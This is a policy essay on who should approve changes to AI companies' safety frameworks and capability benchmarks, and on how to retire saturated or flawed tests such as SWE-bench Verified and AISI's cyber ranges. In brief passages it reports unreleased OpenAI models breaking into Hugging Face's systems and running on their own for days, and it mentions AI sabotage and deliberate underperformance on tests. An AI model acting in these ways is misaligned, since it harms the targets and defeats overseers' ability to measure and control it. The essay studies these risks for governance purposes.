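These rules cover the policy, not the individual tests. Until October 2024, Anthropic had its Board approve evaluations in advance. It stopped because its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. That month it also disclosed in its update log that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its old policy named for testing autonomy (Anthropic, 2026). The old policy was ambiguous and could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic believed the new tasks were a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours, and it may well be right, but it both chose the new tasks and judged them itself.

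OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The leadership appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. The Board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. Several senior staff can propose updates to it, the legal department oversees the process, and material updates go to a board committee "for oversight". OpenAI publishes these updates and its reasons within 30 days of making them, so outsiders may learn of a change after it has taken effect.

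The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for an update at least once a year, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It gives more detail about what the review should consider than about who must approve the result.

### Changing a rule by interpreting it

A company can also change what its framework requires without amending the text. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach High in cybersecurity, without required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently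 for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

The framework gives some support to both sides. It lists the requirement in a table row about long-range autonomy, but the only condition stated there is that a model has High or Critical capability in a tracked area. OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour. The question came up again in July, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reportedly operated on their own for days, which Fortune notes would seem to meet even OpenAI's narrower condition.

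When a similar question came up at Anthropic, the company amended its text. Its threshold for automated AI research can be met if AI doubles the rate of AI progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but continues at its usual pace with them. The tools have then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4, of July 2026, that this would not meet the threshold, because the company wants to detect an acceleration beyond the earlier trend.

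The reasoning is defensible, but this was a loosening for anyone who had read the earlier text the other way. It also has a practical effect, because a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an external review of any Risk Report on such a model that the company has significantly redacted.

### Anthropic's revision before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard, which concerns theft of the model's weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning that the company did not have to be able to stop them. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It changed the decision rule by reducing the protection required for a model that reached the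 threshold, but left the tests and cutoffs the same.

Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the weapons threat behind the standard involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one by defeating a model's safeguards with clever prompts than by stealing the model. Few employees could steal it anyway. For automated AI research, the company worried mainly about sabotage by the AI system itself, which requires no theft.

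Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected at the time that a company should not weaken a standard at the last minute to meet it. He also questioned whether the change was minor, because outsiders could not tell how many employees the new exclusion covered.

Anthropic published its reasons, and they may be sound. But it could have made the same argument months earlier, when no launch was imminent. Outsiders can't tell whether the threat analysis or the launch date prompted the revision. Approval from an independent body would have helped both the company and its critics. Anthropic has since adopted a principle for its safety roadmap, a separate list of goals, that it will try not to weaken goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". The same principle would suit any change that loosens a benchmark.

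### The end of the pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's main reason, which it still gives in the current version, is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

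Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. In April it clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's Risk Reports as a way to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even if Anthropic decides to proceed.

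GovAI is also concerned that the system still relies on self-reporting and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it sees value in a company being honest about its constraints. A company that expects to be able to amend the rule also has less reason to work urgently on safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create this urgency by preventing developers from proceeding without safeguards.

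Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears had not yet arisen when it made the change. It may still have been right to prepare for it, but no test result could settle that. A technical checker can find out whether a corrected benchmark is sound, but cannot determine whether a company should stop while its rivals continue. The approver has to judge that, and here the approver was Anthropic's own Board, although people outside the company would bear much of the risk. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

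OpenAI made a related change in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's framework requires it to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that lowering its own safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

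In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after finding that its model Astra may have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards, so the rewrite would not necessarily loosen the rules. But the 2025 version had anticipated a revision before any model reached Critical, when no decision about a particular model would have depended on the wording.

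### The European Commission's power and its limits

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission drafts and adopts any delegated act that changes the thresholds for models with systemic risk. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can reject the act but not amend it. They have three months to object after the Commission notifies them, and either can extend the period by three more. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object (361 of 720), and the Council needs a qualified majority. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

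Suppose the Commission raised the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The law would no longer presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP had high-impact capabilities, so this would be a loosening change. If 300 members of Parliament voted to object, 200 voted against and the rest stayed away, the objection would fail. Unless the Council objected, the new threshold would take effect.

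The Act already makes it quicker to bring a single model under the rules than to remove it from them. The Commission can designate a model without a delegated act, but a developer that wants the designation reconsidered must wait at least six months and give new reasons.

### The NSA's two roles

The American order does not make clear whether the Director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, designates the models that cross it, or both. In a Federation of American Scientists article of 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu argues that the Director does both, and that this weakens the framework's credibility because no outsider has the expertise and the position to catch errors. The law firm Wiley, in its alert *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, interprets the order to mean that three departments and agencies set the threshold together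 and the Director designates the models. IAPS, an AI policy institute, agrees with Wiley.

The disagreement matters less for independence than it seems, because on every reading of the order the NSA both helps to set the benchmark and applies it. One of the three officials who develop the benchmark is the Secretary of War, who must act through the NSA Director. The Director must consult several other officials before making a determination, but none of them can veto it. A developer may not be able to avoid a determination by staying out of the voluntary framework. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

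Liu proposes that the Department of Defense designate federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Private organisations run these centres in long-term partnership with a government agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* credits this arrangement with allowing objective analysis and rapid technical response. Liu's candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

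This would help with errors. Liu's proposal concerns assessment in general, but the same centres could also check revisions to the benchmark. The proposal would do less to limit the NSA's influence. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors, and the NSA also sponsors one of the four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that relies on NSA funding would find it hard to tell the agency that its threshold is wrong. A centre with a sponsor outside the department would be more independent, but it would need staff with the right clearances.

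| Body that could check a change | Free of developers' money? | Who chooses it | Sees the test evidence? | Can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | OpenAI's leadership | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Partly (trustees hold no shares) | Mainly existing trustees | Through briefings | No |
| Research centres, as Liu proposes | Yes | Department of Defense | Yes | No |
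| European Parliament and Council | Yes | Voters and national governments | Mostly what the Commission supplies | Yes |

Here, only the bodies least able to examine a benchmark can refuse a change to it. Parliament, for example, could vote down a new benchmark but has no means of rerunning it.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that materially modifies its framework, including the thresholds, must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to approve the change.

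Two Californian bills have dealt with outside assessors. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general could have revoked a designation if an organisation lost its independence from the industry or if new technology made its methods obsolete. This would have put pressure on certifiers to update their tests, but nobody would have had the job of approving each revision. AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence and reporting, but it leaves open who may change the tests they use.

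### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath shows how a funder can gain influence over a benchmark without controlling its administrator, in this case Epoch AI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. It could see the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50. While Epoch kept the partnership quiet, some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open.

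Critics mostly worried that OpenAI might train on the problems. But a company with privileged access could also bias a revision of the test by choosing which faults to report. Suppose 20 of the 300 problems are faulty, and ten of the faults lower the score of the company's model while the other ten raise it. The company reports only the ten that lower it, and the administrator confirms and corrects them all. If the model then solves every corrected problem, its score rises by 3.3 percentage points, even though every correction was right. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

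A company that wants to release a system would report the faults that lower its score on tests where a high score favours release, and the faults that raise its score on tests that measure danger. A checker who verifies only the reported faults would approve the revision in both cases. The checker also has to examine a random sample of the tasks that nobody complained about, and disclose who proposed each correction.

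### Easier to tighten than to loosen

Clearing a dangerous model usually does more harm than delaying a safe one, which suggests that loosening a benchmark should be harder than tightening it. A tightening change would take effect at once, and an independent body would review it afterwards. A loosening change would need that body's approval first and then wait for a fixed period. No law or company framework described here contains this rule, although the EU's six-month wait before reconsidering a designation has a similar effect.

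A delay without a review achieves fairly little. Suppose a change would remove safeguards for models in a certain score range, and one model a month scores in that range. If the change is right, all these models are safe, and each month of waiting delays one of them, a loss of one unit. If the change is wrong, a quarter of the models are dangerous, and clearing a dangerous one does 20 units of harm. Delaying a model in the range then saves an average of 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 = 4.25 units, where the 0.75 is the loss from delaying the three quarters that are safe. A month's delay is worthwhile only if the chance that the change is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + 4.25), or about 19%.

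Suppose that a reviewer uses the month to check the change and always catches a mistake, which would otherwise go unnoticed for a year. The review then saves 12 × 4.25 = 51 units if the change is wrong and still loses one unit if it is right, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake exceeds 1/52, or about 2%. Real reviewers miss some mistakes, but even one who caught half of them would justify the wait at a far lower chance of error than a delay without review would require.

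The waiting period should depend on how long a proper check takes. A statistician with the data could have confirmed METR's March correction of its formula within days, so a long wait would have served little purpose. Anthropic's argument about insiders would have taken longer to examine, because it depended on how many employees had access to the model and what they could do with it. A 30-day wait after approval on 14 May 2025 would have delayed the new standard until 13 June. Anthropic could then have launched Claude Opus 4 on time by meeting the old standard, or 22 days late under the new one.

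The rule itself biases reviewers against loosening the test. A reviewer who wrongly approves a looser test may be blamed for a disaster, while hardly anyone notices when a refusal delays a safe model. Corrections that tighten the test would then accumulate, making it stricter than the evidence supports. Setting a deadline for the review and requiring written reasons for each refusal would reduce this bias. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the safeguards should stay in place and the decision should pass to another body named in advance. The change should not be approved automatically, because that would reward anyone who could slow the review down.

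Rules that allow benchmarks to be tightened quickly can also be abused. A developer that already has strong safeguards loses little when the cutoff drops, but a smaller competitor may have to delay its launch while it builds them. In the later review, the reviewer should check who proposed the change and which companies it affects, and the change should lapse unless the reviewer confirms it.

### Changes that work in both directions

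Many revisions tighten a test for some models and loosen it for others. OpenAI's 2025 revision made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category and removed persuasion from the framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the argument for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". He also reported an assessment by OpenAI's o3 model that recommended reinstating it at least as a research category. An approver who could only accept or reject the whole document would have had to give up one change to stop the other.

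Separate changes like these can go to separate votes. A revised test is harder to split, since one new set of tasks may raise some models' scores and lower others'. The approver can instead divide the change by its effect on models. Suppose that out of 100 models, 36 trigger safeguards on the old version and 34 on the new one, with 28 in both groups. The six that trigger safeguards only on the new version should get them at once. The eight that trigger them only on the old version should keep them until the reviewer approves the new one, so 42 models have safeguards in the meantime. The rule is therefore to apply safeguards to any model that reaches the cutoff on either version, and an administrator already running both can follow it without classifying the revision as tightening or loosening.

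The interim group grows if the administrator issues another revision before the reviewer has decided on the last one. Except in an emergency, the administrator should propose one revision at a time.

### Finding people to check

Few people can do this work, and separating the roles requires more of them. Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for the external reviews it wants. Government is short of people too. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff at CISA, one of the three agencies behind the American benchmark, and forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials. If CISA cannot contribute much, the NSA has even more influence over the test.

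Checking a revision takes less work than creating it because the checker doesn't have to invent new tasks. The checker can run stored models on both versions, recalculate the conversion between the two versions' scores and examine a sample of tasks. When time is short, the checker should start with changes that make the benchmark easier to pass for models near the cutoff.

The same few reviewers may become too close to the companies that hire them. Anthropic requires its external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. It also wants reviewers who have incentives to be candid, and says that a team would be unsuitable if, for example, it depended "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue, reputation and success. A firm that earns 90% of its income from AI developers might not fit that description, yet still have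 a strong reason to please them. To reduce this pressure, all developers could pay into a common fund and a public body could assign the reviewers, so that a reviewer who refused a change would not lose the next contract.

That remedy would not work for a government benchmark if the agency running it also chose the reviewers. Another part of government, such as a legislative auditor with cleared staff, would have to choose them. This would take longer to arrange, but Liu's argument about cost applies here too. The extra time and staff are manageable when the assessors already have contracts, secure facilities and technical experts, so the administrator should arrange these before it needs to change the test.

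## When and how to retire a benchmark

Epoch AI could repair FrontierMath because most of its problems were sound. An administrator gains much less from repairing a test that every new model passes, or one whose answers are in every model's training data. In those cases, the administrator has to decide how to retire the test and what happens to the releases that depended on it.

In a correction, the administrator repairs the benchmark's faults and keeps it in use. Deprecation is a formal declaration that people should no longer use a benchmark for new evaluations. It can apply to the whole benchmark or only to some tasks or one version. In a silent abandonment, the administrator stops answering error reports or a company drops the test from its releases, without any announcement, and other users have to notice for themselves.

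Abandoning a threshold benchmark without announcing it is especially risky because the decision rule still depends on the test. Suppose a company requires safeguards for any model that solves at least 60% of a test's 50 tasks, and nobody maintains the test anymore. An update to software the test depends on stops five tasks from running, and the harness records them as failures. A model that would have solved 32 tasks (64%), including those five, now scores 27 (54%). The company releases it without safeguards, although nobody decided to loosen the rule.

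### A procedure for deprecation

At a workshop on AI governance in July 2025, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues proposed a framework for deprecating benchmarks. Their paper, *Deprecating Benchmarks*, lists seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark, and it treats an update that keeps the sound parts of a test as partial deprecation.

| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are near the maximum | MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge |
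| Contamination | Models have memorised the test | Leaked questions and answers |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers reward a shortcut | A model passes a test of spotting anomalies by calling everything normal |
| High annotation error rate | Too many answers or labels are wrong | Errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions that researchers checked |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters | Unscrambling words, as a test of reasoning |
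| Invalidated assumptions | The test is simpler than real use | Finding one fact in a long text, when real systems combine several |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of a task or label has changed | Social conventions that shift after the test is written |

The framework has no numerical triggers. San Joaquin and colleagues consider them beyond the paper's scope and want the criteria to work like case law, with precedents accumulating.

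An administrator with a cutoff can set a more specific trigger for retiring a test. On a 500-task test, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Ten faulty tasks can shift the score by at most two points, about the same as the standard error, while 80 can shift it by up to 16. A sensible trigger would be the point at which known faults could move a model's score across the band around the cutoff. But if the trigger is published, someone who wants the test retired will know how many tasks to leak.

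The procedure has three phases. In the assessment phase, the administrator regularly checks how close scores are to the ceiling, reads published criticism and asks users for their views. Leaked items or skewed answers may need only partial deprecation, because the administrator can remove or rebalance them. An obsolete task or a false assumption usually requires full deprecation.

In the reporting phase, the administrator publishes its reasons for retiring the benchmark, a timetable, any alternative test and guidance on interpreting old results. In the notification phase, it announces the decision where it first published the benchmark, marks the benchmark as retired in catalogues, much as journals mark retracted articles, and contacts users whose evaluations may no longer be valid.

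Government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations could also deprecate a test. Some tests have no maintainers left, and outsiders may be better placed to notice that an assumption no longer holds. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a university group has run out of money to maintain a test of AI help with making controlled chemicals. A safety institute asks the group to deprecate the test, gets no reply within a set period and deprecates it itself. In another, the institute deprecates the test first because the matter is urgent. The group appeals and adds new data and compounds, and the institute then directs users to the improved version.

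An appeals process needs at least a contact person, a timetable and the option of partial rather than full deprecation. San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend a review board of independent experts.

They suggest that the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, keep lists of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The Office would notify national authorities, and companies selling models in the EU would have to update their published test results by a date the Office sets. They base this partly on the Commission's power under Article 51 of the AI Act to supplement benchmarks, which it exercises through delegated acts. A list that changed a model's legal classification might therefore take months to adopt.

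The framework mainly addresses companies that keep flawed tests because their models do well on them. With a danger test, a company may instead want to retire a sound test because its next model is about to fail it by reaching the cutoff. Outsiders therefore need to be able to appeal against a retirement as well.

The paper includes a fictional notice withdrawing faulty tasks from the coding test SWE-bench. The notice gives six months' warning before taking effect in November 2025, and names SWE-bench Verified as the alternative. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified three months after that date.

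### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified because the original test underestimated what models could do. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the original problems and rejected 68.3% of them, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI and the original researchers released a set of 500 problems on 13 August 2024. GPT-4o, then a leading model, had a best score of 16% on the old set and 33.2% on the new one.

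The announcement linked the test to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. SWE-bench was one of several evaluations that the company used to track the Medium level of "Model Autonomy", a risk category at the time, so it did not settle the decision alone. OpenAI also warned that models had probably seen some of the problems in training, since the problems came from public code.

OpenAI removed the threshold tied to SWE-bench Verified before it stopped using the benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* made long-range autonomy a research category, a label for risks that did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The revised framework also had no Medium level, but OpenAI kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

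On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that demanded a particular implementation or checked for features the description never mentioned. The researchers also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce details of some problems or solutions from memory.

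The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* gave the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but it applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%. The leading models were therefore close to the highest score possible without passing problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such problems, apparently with help from what it remembered.

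OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. Scale Labs, which administers the test, explains in *SWE-Bench Pro* that it uses some private code, along with code under licences that should discourage companies from training on it. OpenAI had checked SWE-bench Pro for leaks and found fewer and milder cases, but it reported no audit of the test's grading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong page, describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24% of the problems unsolvable. The auditor reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

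In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the test was faulty.

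If 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of them. That was possible because some graders accepted incomplete work. The benchmark could therefore overstate a model's ability as well as understate it, and no simple adjustment to the score would fix that.

OpenAI made both decisions itself. Its February post mentions no consultation with the researchers who maintain the original SWE-bench. Willison (2026) noted in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that those researchers had published new results for current models four days before the post. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the test "Flawed" but describes evaluations on the 484 problems that work on Epoch's systems. The benchmark therefore had no single status that a decision rule could rely on.

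The Decoder suggested that OpenAI had a strategic motive, since a leaked test can make rivals look better. That is possible, but OpenAI published detailed evidence, and in July it retracted its own advice. The more obvious weakness was the lack of preparation. OpenAI gave no advance notice of either withdrawal, and the replacement it recommended lasted less than five months. In July it named no successor and asked others to build better tests. It said that such results inform its safety decisions, including those under the Preparedness Framework, but it did not explain what would replace them.

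In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish its audit results, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Users would get earlier warning because they could see the two scores diverge before anyone withdrew the benchmark.

### How quickly cyber tests expire

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has repeatedly had to replace its hacking tests. In 2025 a model completed one of its expert-level tasks for the first time, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding on nearly all the longest tasks in its suite, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

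AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges in that round. It finished a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten.

Public tests were also becoming too easy for AI systems. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, July 2026) reports a claim by David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, that his AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in that claim, but other results are consistent with it. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI's score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 78.5% to 100% between two models released less than two months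 apart.

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded on the first try, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. The model solved the range in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

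Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of the result, including that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no security team was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI plans to correct the error and test attacks from both outside and inside the network.

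Part of the problem is that models improve while a new test is being built. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it slightly more than doubles in the five months it takes to build a range. For a new test to remain difficult for a year after it opens, or 17 months after construction begins, its tasks would have to be 2^(17/4.7), or about 12, times as long as those models can complete at the start of construction. If models can already do 12-hour tasks, the new ones would have to take nearly four working weeks. This calculation is rough because length is only one source of difficulty, but it suggests that adding slightly harder tasks doesn't help for long.

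FrontierCyber, from the AI security company Irregular, avoids depending on known answers. It gives models real phones, databases and networks with no planted flaws, and records partial progress with hidden markers. It took six months to build, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). FrontierCyber can still go out of date, because a flaw that was secret when Irregular set up a task may be public a week later. Irregular therefore ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot of the systems and scoring rules.

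### The gap between METR's task suites

METR's measure of time horizons reached its limit in a similar way. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR warned about horizons above 16 hours in May and published its next update on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new evaluations added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. For the roughly six months in between, a decision rule with a cutoff of, say, 40 hours would have had no reliable test. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol during that time and got the three widely different horizons described earlier.

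AI may widen such gaps, because for now models seem to be better at helping to find faults in tests than at designing replacements. OpenAI's agents helped to find faults in SWE-bench Pro that would once have been too expensive to look for. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

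### What to do when there is no successor

An administrator whose test has expired needs a fallback, the rule that applies until a replacement is ready. It has four main options.

| Fallback | A dangerous model | A safe model | Who gains if the successor is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old test | May be cleared if the cutoff is beyond the test's range | Is treated much as before | Developers whose models the old test underestimates |
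| Suspend the threshold | Escapes the safeguards | Avoids unnecessary delay | Every developer with a model near the cutoff |
| Rely on expert judgement | Depends on the evidence experts see | Depends on the same evidence | Whoever supplies that evidence |
| Treat the threshold as crossed | Gets safeguards | Gets safeguards it doesn't need | Developers that already have strong safeguards |

Keeping the old test is cheap and lets outsiders compare results over time, but the administrator may have to limit the model so that the test can still measure it. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of shorter tests. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that without this limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit, and cost $168. The limit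 is reasonable for studying a trend, but a real attacker could easily afford to exceed it.

Suspending the threshold is at least an honest response to the missing evidence. But it also gives a developer near the cutoff a reason to discredit the test and to delay helping with a new one, because the rule doesn't apply until a replacement is ready.

Experts can act quickly and consider evidence that no single test covers. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, though part of its evidence came from OpenAI. Experts' forecasts deserve less trust. AISI built the Zero Energy range and knew the field as well as anyone, but wrongly expected the range to last through 2026. A panel should therefore judge what the model has already done under strong elicitation rather than rely on predictions of what models will be able to do next.

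Treating the threshold as crossed reverses the incentive that suspension creates, because the missing test then counts against the developer and gives it a reason to help pay for a successor. San Joaquin and colleagues similarly propose that authorities discourage the use of deprecated benchmarks by blocking access to models tested on them.

### Precautionary classification

Anthropic and OpenAI have already applied safeguards without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a similar decision that year. The company treated the product as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

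In August 2026 OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Later results from Zero Energy support OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra meet that threshold, according to a Romanian news report, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The warning therefore turned out to be well founded. A similar warning about biology would be harder to check, because researchers cannot safely run a full attack to see whether it works.

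All of these models reached the market, so the approach can work, but that doesn't show that a regulator could impose it on everyone. The companies chose when to be cautious and had the money to build the safeguards. A small developer might have to cancel a release, particularly at the Critical level.

Restrictions on a model can burden its users too. OpenAI built the public version of GPT-6 Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, and these refusals can also hinder people trying to defend their own systems. OpenAI requires extra vetting for wider access to GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capabilities, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

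A company that presumes every new model is High also has less reason to find out which ones are. It may then keep the presumption permanently, or abandon it without having learned anything. The administrator should set a date for reviewing the presumption and state in advance what evidence would overturn it.

### What an easy test can still show

Even if strong models all pass an old test, it can still identify weak ones, just as Zero Energy separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the newer models. The administrator therefore doesn't have to presume that every model is dangerous. Someone who can break into a hardened company network can normally also find a simple flaw in a small program, so a model that repeatedly fails the simple task, even with good tools and strong elicitation, probably lacks the harder ability too.

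Whether a low score remains useful depends on why the test is being retired. Leaked answers tend to raise scores, so failing a leaked test is even stronger evidence of weakness. Graders that reject correct answers lower scores, so the size of the fault matters. A model that scores 10% on SWE-bench Verified has solved 50 of its 500 problems. If none of those 50 is among the 82 problems known to be faulty, the model has solved 50 of the other 418, or 12%, and is still weak. On the same assumption, a score of 75% would become 90%, so the original score would be a poor basis for clearing the model for release.

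A model may also fail an easy exercise for a trivial reason yet succeed at a harder one. The administrator should use several easy tests that cover different necessary skills, check for deliberate underperformance and give the model enough attempts. A model that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate of up to 22%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

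Suppose developers finish 12 models while there is no successor benchmark. Four clearly fail the easy tests and are safe, and one of the other eight is dangerous. Treating all 12 as having crossed the threshold delays 11 safe models. Exempting the four that fail the easy tests reduces that to seven. If clearing a dangerous model is again 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one, suspending the threshold is as bad as 20 delays because it clears the dangerous model.

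The best fallback is therefore probably to use the old test to clear models that are plainly too weak to be dangerous, apply safeguards to all the others, and let developers present evidence to an independent panel that their model should be exempt.

### The retirement notice

San Joaquin and colleagues' deprecation report covers most of what an administrator needs to publish when it withdraws a test. For a threshold benchmark, the administrator also needs to state a fallback. The table compares the full list with OpenAI's February post, although OpenAI was withdrawing from a research test and had no duty to publish every item.

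| Item | What the administrator should state | OpenAI on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The fault and the evidence for it | Audit results and examples of leaked solutions |
| Date | When the test stops counting | Immediately |
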